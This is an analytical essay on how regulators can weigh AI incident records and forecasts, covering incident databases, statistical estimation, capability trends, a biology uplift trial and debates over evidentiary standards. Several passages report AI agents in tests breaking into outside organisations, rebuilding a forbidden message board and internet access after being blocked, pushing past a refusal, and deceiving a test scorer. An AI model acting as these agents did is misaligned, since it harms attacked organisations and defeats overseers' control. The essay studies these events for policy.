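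Other developers were also slow to disclose breaches. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. A Google model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, and that breach also became public only months later. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the Google breach as the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach seems to have happened a month before.

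A regulator who searched the public record on 15 July would have found neither Anthropic's break-ins nor the Medicare breach, and the attack on Hugging Face became public only the next day. From published incidents alone, the regulator could reasonably have concluded that AI agents rarely attacked real organisations.

Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. In September researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Outsiders could see the posts because they were on a public website, but an agent that only reads files leaves much less evidence that outsiders can find.

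The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A developer that made no such search could truthfully report fewer incidents, even if its agents behaved worse.

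### What incident databases collect

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors review them and group reports about the same event into one incident. Most of the reports are news articles. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent project that began in 2019, also relies on volunteers and public sources, and it includes controversies as well as harmful events. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the news for possible incidents and hazards and sort them into categories.

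AI incident databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and for finding cases to investigate, but much less useful for measuring how common a harm is. Journalists are more likely to cover an incident if it is new, easy to explain, or involves a famous company, so they may not report the five-hundredth time a chatbot invents a legal case. A hiring system that unfairly rejects a few more applicants each week might never make the news, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

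The databases also count different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm, whereas the OECD would call some of those events hazards. Reclassifying near misses could change a total substantially even if AI systems behaved the same.

No database records how much people use AI, so a rise in recorded incidents does not prove that AI has become more dangerous. If a database had 100 incidents one year and 200 the next (invented numbers), but people used AI four times as much in the second year, the rate of recorded incidents would have halved. Aviation regulators can compare accidents with flights or hours flown, but nobody publishes a comparable total for AI agents. Developers could supply part of it, such as the number of hours their agents spent online.

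The choice of denominator matters even within one incident. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of it. The 90 percent figure is useful for predicting what agents do once they have found such a board, while the 3.5 percent figure describes the test as a whole. Neither is the rate for ordinary customers' agents. The agents also influenced one another, so their decisions are not 700 independent pieces of evidence.

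### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that database A holds 60 incidents, database B holds 50, and 15 appear in both. B has found 15 of A's 60 incidents, or a quarter. If B also found a quarter of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of 200:

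60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

Together the databases hold 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different incidents, so about 105 of the estimated 200 would be missing from both. An overlap of only 15 could easily have been larger or smaller by chance, so even if the method's assumptions hold, a rough 95 percent range for the total is 130 to 260.

The most important assumption is independence, meaning that an incident's presence in A must not make it more or less likely to appear in B. AI incident databases probably violate this because they draw on many of the same news stories. A widely reported incident is likely to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Incidents that companies keep secret have almost no chance of appearing in either. The estimate of 200 would then roughly count the incidents that became public, and could leave out hundreds that did not.

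The estimate will instead be too high if A covers mainly English-language news and B mainly Spanish, because they will share few incidents. Editors might also describe the same event so differently that nobody recognises the match. Missing five of the 15 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

A regulator could improve the method by using sources that collect incidents in different ways, such as confidential company reports and insurance claims. The result from news-based databases is better treated as a rough minimum than as a count of all incidents, provided their editors match entries carefully and cover similar countries.

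### What a clean record proves

Sometimes the evidence is that no serious incident has occurred. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 similar AI models have each been in use for ten months without one. That is 300 model-months of use.

A clean record can limit how high the risk is likely to be, but it cannot show that the risk is zero. If the chance of an incident is 1 percent per model-month, the chance of seeing none in 300 model-months is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, which is unlikely but possible. At 2 percent per model-month, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, so a rate that high would be hard to reconcile with the record. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without an event, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 model-months, that is 1 percent per model-month.

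A monthly rate of 1 percent gives each model about an 11 percent chance of at least one incident over a year. With 30 models in use, the regulator should expect three or four incidents a year. If the feared event is a mass-casualty attack, even a rate of one in 10,000 per model-month might be unacceptable. A regulator would need about 30,000 model-months without such an attack to bring the upper limit on the estimated rate that low.

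The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. Despite the Medicare breach, June appeared to have no incidents to everyone outside OpenAI, and apparently to OpenAI as well. If developers detect only half of all incidents, the upper limit doubles to 2 percent. The rule also requires the months to be independent, but 30 models that share a safeguard could all fail for the same reason.

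The limit is even less reliable for a new model, because the old models may be poor evidence of what it will do. It may be able to carry out attacks that its predecessors could not, or have tools that they lacked. Judged only on its own record, it starts with no clean months, and after three the exact upper limit is still about 63 percent a month (the shortcut does not work for so few trials). The older models' record is still of some use if the new model is similar to them, but the regulator has to justify that similarity with evidence from outside the calculation, such as tests of both models under the same conditions.

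### Whether incidents will recur or grow worse

The history of the July attack includes at least one failed repair. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test that later led to the attack, but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal system. OpenAI removed their access, blocked the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

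Many people see this mainly as a failure of ordinary security and oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and given agents tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. When Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation during a test, it blamed a misconfiguration, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

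OpenAI's technical report supports this view to some extent. It describes the attack as "an outlier scenario" and says that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software the company uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring, but OpenAI made the measurement itself, after the attack. Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs very many agents. If 10 percent of agents misbehaved in testing and 0.1 percent in ordinary use (invented numbers), 10,000 agents in ordinary use would still produce ten cases.

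The same report presents the attack as a sign of dangerous capability. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, and elsewhere calls it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning shot and said it "might be the last one we get". The agents found weaknesses that the software's developers did not know about, combined them, and divided the work among themselves. Poor oversight gave them time to do this, but much weaker models could not have used it so well.

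Both explanations are partly right about July, but they lead to different predictions. If poor security was the main cause, developers can prevent most future break-ins by building better sandboxes and responding faster to alerts. If capability mattered more, the danger will spread as other models catch up, including models that criminals can download and run without safeguards. OpenAI expects many models from other developers to reach comparable capabilities soon.

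The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence of dangerous capability, and some of the other incidents are weaker evidence. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an old system the government wanted to replace. That case is better evidence that an agent will push past a refusal than that it can breach a well-protected target.

Two experiments could help separate the causes. Researchers could test an older model in a copy of the flawed environment, and the July model in a well-secured one. If the older model also escaped, weak security would be the more likely explanation. Capability would be more likely if the July model also escaped from the secure environment. METR could not have run the second experiment because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model after the attack and did not let the investigators use it.

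METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded three questions directly relevant to future risk: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine how training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

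*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even while they were working hard to deceive the scorer. The attack therefore looks more like an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test than an attempt to escape human control. But METR found that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task, so a regulator could not assume that a clear instruction would have stopped them.

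## How reliable forecasts of AI capability and risk are

Regulators need forecasts as well as records of past break-ins, because those records don't show what next year's agents will be able to do. Some forecasters extrapolate from past test results. Others survey experts, or calculate the probability of a harm from the steps that lead to it, and developers judge whether their own models have become dangerous. In recent years forecasters have often underestimated how well models would score on tests. But they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a biology laboratory, which is closer than test scores are to the harm that regulators worry about.

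### Extending a trend line

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, which times skilled people on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long the tasks would take them. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for two hours.

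Plotting these horizons against model release dates gives a growth rate that depends heavily on when the data start. These are the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with the growth each implies.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
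| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress was slower in the early years, so a trend line that starts in 2019 rises less steeply than one that starts in 2024. The recent period is a better guide if something lasting changed in 2024, but it contains fewer models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a large share of developers' computing power.

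The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

Even a single model's time horizon is imprecise. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours with all the tasks and just over seven without the publicly available ones. When the analyst replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell to nine hours because the fitted curve became steeper. The same analysis describes a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by a larger proportion than older models', so the growth rates from January are probably slightly too high. In METR's *Time horizon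 limitations* (2026), a researcher who helped develop the method writes that many people overstate its precision.

A new model that lands far from the line is evidence against the trend. This happened to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure that ministers publicised in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

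AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction". But an official who used the eight-month doubling time to decide how soon hospitals needed better defences would have been treating it as one. That official would have planned for task lengths to grow less than threefold in a year, when they grow almost sixfold if the doubling time is 4.7 months.

The tests are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and METR considers its own time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A forecast of a 40-hour horizon for next year may be impossible to check unless someone builds longer tasks first.

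### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

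This comparison needs some care because the benchmark's problems change, so a later model could score lower on a harder set. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that 33 percent was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. A single problem moves the score by almost 7 percentage points. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks too.

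A regulator who saw only the median would also miss the disagreement among the superforecasters. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030, which would be much faster progress than the median forecast.

Individual forecasters have made similar mistakes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest time horizon on METR's tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. The forecaster soon decided that the forecast was too low. The percentiles made the mistake easier to see than it would have been with a prediction of "rapid progress".

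Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025, later graded real progress as slower than in the scenario. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" has moved later. This shift is weaker evidence of an error than a graded prediction, because it shows only that forecasters have changed their minds. But both examples are reasons not to adjust every AI forecast towards faster progress.

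### Calculating the risk from a chain of events

None of these numbers is an estimate of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. They want analysts to base their estimates on step-by-step scenarios instead, as developers are asked to do under the EU's Code of Practice. The university team did this on a small scale when it multiplied three probabilities to get a 5 percent chance of a hospital shutdown.

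Engineers in older industries have several ways to estimate risk more thoroughly. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where data are missing, analysts can test experts' judgment on questions with known answers, then ask them for a range instead of a single figure. Monte Carlo simulation can then repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges.

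Suppose the experts think the team's three inputs could plausibly range from 25 to 75 percent, 20 to 60 percent, and 10 to 40 percent. The chance of a shutdown is then 0.5 percent if every input is at its lowest and 18 percent if every input is at its highest. Most simulated results would fall well inside those limits, but the single figure of 5 percent did not show how far apart the limits are.

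Touzet and colleagues add that published models tend to leave out how events depend on one another. If a hospital has two safeguards that each fail in 10 percent of attacks, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent of attacks. If the same stolen password defeats both, both fail in 10 percent. Assuming independence changes the result tenfold, so a regulator should ask about it early.

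The easiest way to refute a risk model is to show that one of its inputs is wrong. For example, drills could show that hospital staff contain intruders much more often than the modelling team assumed.

Risk estimates leave out any route to harm that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. It cites an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. This is a good example of professionals estimating the cost of something that has never happened. But the insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off, so the exercise does not show that they could have estimated its probability.

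### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers usually decide in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, then test each new model for those capabilities. This used to be fairly easy in biology. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) explains that companies could help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A score that high doesn't prove that a beginner could make a virus with the model's help, but it means the test can no longer help rule that out.

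When a company says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, part of the reason may be that its tests have become too easy. The statement is also very hard to prove wrong, because if later research finds that the model gives no useful help, the company can truthfully reply that it had only admitted to not knowing. A company that says it has ruled the capability out takes more of a risk, because one convincing demonstration would prove it wrong.

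A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger could make that statement much more informative by saying what evidence would settle the matter. It might commit to treating a model as dangerous if beginners who use it succeed at a set of laboratory tasks at least 15 percentage points more often than beginners who don't. A regulator could then ask for that experiment, and both would know beforehand how to interpret the result.

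### The biology trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience from the Boston area. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff taught them safety but no biology.

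The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

The trial leaves open whether AI helps beginners. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

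Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 69 percent grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. The AI group generally got further through the steps of each task. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

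*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve on a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to see whether cells look healthy, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models also frequently gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner would struggle to notice. A regulator who estimated the risk of a biological attack from the computer-based study alone would probably overestimate how much those models helped beginners in the laboratory.

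Forecasters made roughly that mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. For the AI group, superforecasters predicted 16 percent and virologists 40 percent. The virologists knew the work best and were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 of them.

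The same forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change seems right, because the trial was about one obstacle among many. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the internet group. The median answer was 0.7 percent. A regulator can use this answer to check later whether forecasters respond to evidence as they said they would.

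The trial leaves other questions open. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got better help. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that beginners are the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts sooner and more dangerously. That is plausible, but a trial with experts would be harder to run. The models tested are also out of date, as developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

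The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four over a year. A developer relying on the trial's main result still could not rule out that its model more than doubled a beginner's chance of success. A regulator who demands proof that a model gives no dangerous help should know how large an experiment such proof would require.

### The argument against extinction probabilities

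Nobody can run a trial to find out how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments should not base policy on estimates of this probability (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability is not an explanation. If somebody announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking others to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods works for extinction from AI.

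Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps much in estimating whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Carpenter and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to use a detailed scenario to break an unprecedented event into steps. Some of those steps may have precedents, although the step at which people permanently lose control does not.

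A theory can sometimes replace precedent. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact big enough to wipe out humanity, though nobody has observed one, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory of how AI technology and its governance will develop. This part of the argument seems right to most people who have looked for one, including many who are worried about AI.

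Forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

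Track records are little help in deciding whose estimates of rare events to trust, according to a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. They compare the two using two common scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

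These huge numbers depend on a setup in which the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough for them to disagree. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, and we look only at a thousand events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent. He expects ten of them to happen, but if their true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 1 percent, only about five will. Those thousand questions would usually be enough to show which forecaster was better.

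So it is possible, though laborious, to test whether someone exaggerates rare risks in general. But someone with a good record on rare floods or bank failures may still forecast extinction from AI badly, and the lack of similar events again makes this hard to check. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions that had been decided by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, which gives no reason to prefer 0.38 percent to 3 percent.

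Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge that the estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but set those reasons aside because, they argue, advocates of restrictions have to justify their numbers. Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers would not accept this argument.

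They conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader objected, with good reason, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. The essay makes a strong case against using 3 percent, or any other estimate of extinction risk, in a regulatory decision, but it does not show that the risk is small.

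The argument is also much weaker against other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, because these happen often enough to show who is good at predicting them. The argument partly applies to the hospital estimate, because only some of its steps have precedents.

### Testing a forecast before relying on it

A regulator can start by asking what a forecast assumes, because a headline figure often omits the conditions needed to interpret it. AISI's estimate that AI hacking ability doubles every five months is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, in self-contained exercises, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI also says that its results do not show how models would perform against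 well-defended systems.

The forecaster should also have a scored record on similar questions, based on earlier forecasts that gave probabilities and dates. Experts guessed too low on the programming test and too high on the biology trial, so a good score on one kind of question is a poor reason to trust a forecast of the other.

A forecast is more reliable if someone else has repeated the work behind it. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models' hacking ability with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This is fairly close to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, which makes it much more likely that ability on such tests is doubling within months. But Lyptus used METR's method, and AISI's is similar, so any weakness in the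 method could affect both results.

Forecasters should disclose who paid them and what they stand to gain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers limited the risk of bias by publicly registering their main outcome measure before the participants started work, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. These safeguards are missing when a developer uses unpublished tests to predict that its own model will be safe.

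Finally, a forecast needs a review date. METR's researcher suggests running biology trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Forecasts of hacking ability may need review sooner. AISI used its estimate of eight months only from November to February, so a regulator who had adopted it with an annual review would have relied on an abandoned figure for most of the year. It would be safer to review the forecast every few months, and immediately if a new model falls outside the predicted range.

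## The arguments for one standard and for two

Even a forecast that passes these checks describes harm that has not happened. Some people think such a forecast should have to meet the same standard as a report of past harm before a government restricts AI. Others would accept weaker evidence for a forecast if the feared harm is very large. Several arguments on each side hold for how probable the harm must be but not for how good the evidence must be, or the reverse.

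### The argument for one standard

Mani Basharzad, a research associate at a free-market think tank in London, takes the strictest view. His article for FEE, *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), responds to an open letter whose signatories, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Tyler Cowen, expected AI to displace many workers and wanted governments to act now. He objects to building rules around "what might happen, rather than what has happened", and would do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. His examples are all about jobs and growth. Waiting is safer with job losses than with a biological attack, because job losses usually build up over months or years and statisticians measure them regularly.

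Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should go beyond existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk. The firm's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* makes a similar argument and adds that existing criminal and consumer protection laws should still apply to people who do wrong with AI.

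Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental shift in policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The difference matters for cyberattacks, because if AI lets criminals exploit familiar weaknesses ten times as often, it adds a lot of risk but perhaps not a new class of risk.

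Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence of risk but don't require evidence of past harm. Their 2024 article also calls for an early warning system because they expected much riskier models in the near future, which is itself a forecast. Only Basharzad clearly requires that harm has already happened.

1. *A restriction costs the same whatever evidence supports it.*

If a regulator delays a model by six months, the developer loses the same revenue and customers wait just as long whether the regulator was reacting to a break-in or to a forecast of one. Basharzad adds that rules can protect established companies from new competitors. It therefore seems fair to demand equally good reasons in both cases.

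A regulator can have equally good reasons to prevent two harms that are not equally probable. Suppose a delay costs $200 million. If it removes a 5 percent chance of $10 billion in damage, it prevents an expected loss of $500 million and is worth the cost. It is not worth the cost if it only prevents a repeat of a break-in that did $1 million in damage, even if the repeat is certain and the break-in is well documented.

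Supporters of one standard can reply that the 5 percent is much less certain than the $1 million. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is only $50 million and the delay isn't worthwhile. This uncertainty is a good reason to check the estimate carefully, but not to ignore it until it passes 50 percent.

2. *Forecasts are easier to bend to an interest than records.*

Inventing a break-in is harder than skewing a forecast, because it requires faking the logs and hoping that the supposed victim stays quiet, while a forecaster can make a trend line steeper by choosing a convenient starting year. Casado thinks that many fears about AI have been far removed from reality. He points out that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 language model, too dangerous to release. Others expected AI-generated videos to skew the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example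 of this.

These examples are weak evidence of a general bias, because Casado picked two forecasts he thought had failed, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast models would improve. His judgment that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" dates from December 2024, before AI agents broke into real organisations.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado said, according to Fortune (2024). Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article's authors then added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but policymakers would want to know about them.

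Companies can also distort incident records by choosing what to disclose, so an agency should check for conflicts of interest in incident reports as well as forecasts.

3. *Unproven fears have no natural limit.*

People can always imagine disasters beyond the incidents that have already happened. A post from the Institute for New Economic Thinking compares predictions about AI's economic impact to Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody can disprove the teapot's existence, so anyone who claims it exists has to supply the evidence.

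The problem is worst when the imagined harm is enormous. Suppose someone says that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which could seem to justify almost any restriction. But the probability may be only a guess, and a guess of one in a billion would lower the expected number to eight.

The teapot is a poor comparison for forecasts that someone can test, such as the prediction that AI would help novices in a biology laboratory. A regulator could exclude purely hypothetical risks, as European courts do. It would then reject the one-in-a-million chance but could still consider the 5 percent chance of a hospital shutdown, if the university team could support each input to its estimate.

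4. *Officials must be answerable for what they claim.*

If an official wrongly says that an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital can correct her, but if she forecasts a 5 percent chance of a shutdown this year and none occurs, nobody can show that she was wrong. She could restrict companies for years on the basis of such forecasts without anyone catching a mistake. Basharzad makes a similar complaint about the open letter, saying that the word "could" qualifies every prediction in it.

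Officials who give probabilities and dates are easier to hold to account, because others can score their forecasts.

Opponents of regulation also make forecasts. Basharzad warns that the urge to regulate immediately "may prove more dangerous than AI itself", and Casado predicts that attempts to "regulate math" will fail. A rule against relying on forecasts without a record of harm would also apply to theirs. Casado can cite some records, such as earlier efforts to put back doors into encryption, but he would have to show that AI rules resemble those efforts.

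Supporters of a single standard could reply that whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof. Many people would agree, but this burden would apply equally to a restriction that followed an incident, so it is not a reason to treat forecasts and incident records alike.

### The argument for a lower bar on forecasts

Casper and colleagues are among the strongest critics of a high evidentiary standard, though they would not let a government act on just any forecast. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. They mainly want early process rules, which would produce better evidence.

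The California Report broadens what counts as evidence to include historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. Rishi Bommasani, one of its authors, was also the first author of the 2024 article that called for a high standard. He can consistently hold both views, because a forecast can count as evidence and still be too weak to justify a severe measure.

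1. *Some harms are irreversible.*

A legislature can repeal a rule, but nobody can bring back people who died in an attack or recall a model that criminals have downloaded. The California Report adds the example of the early internet, where mistakes remained reversible but became very expensive to fix. Researchers were already writing about poor computer security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained even after that, because the network had been built on its early design.

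Casado also mentions internet worms like this one as a new class of risk that justified new policy. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should have acted before the worm. Their account does not show that officials in the 1970s could have known which protections to require, or what a stricter design would have cost.

2. *The first incident may be the catastrophe.*

The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. According to Casper and colleagues, that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are very weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of disaster on every flight would still have about a 5 percent chance of nine successes in a row.

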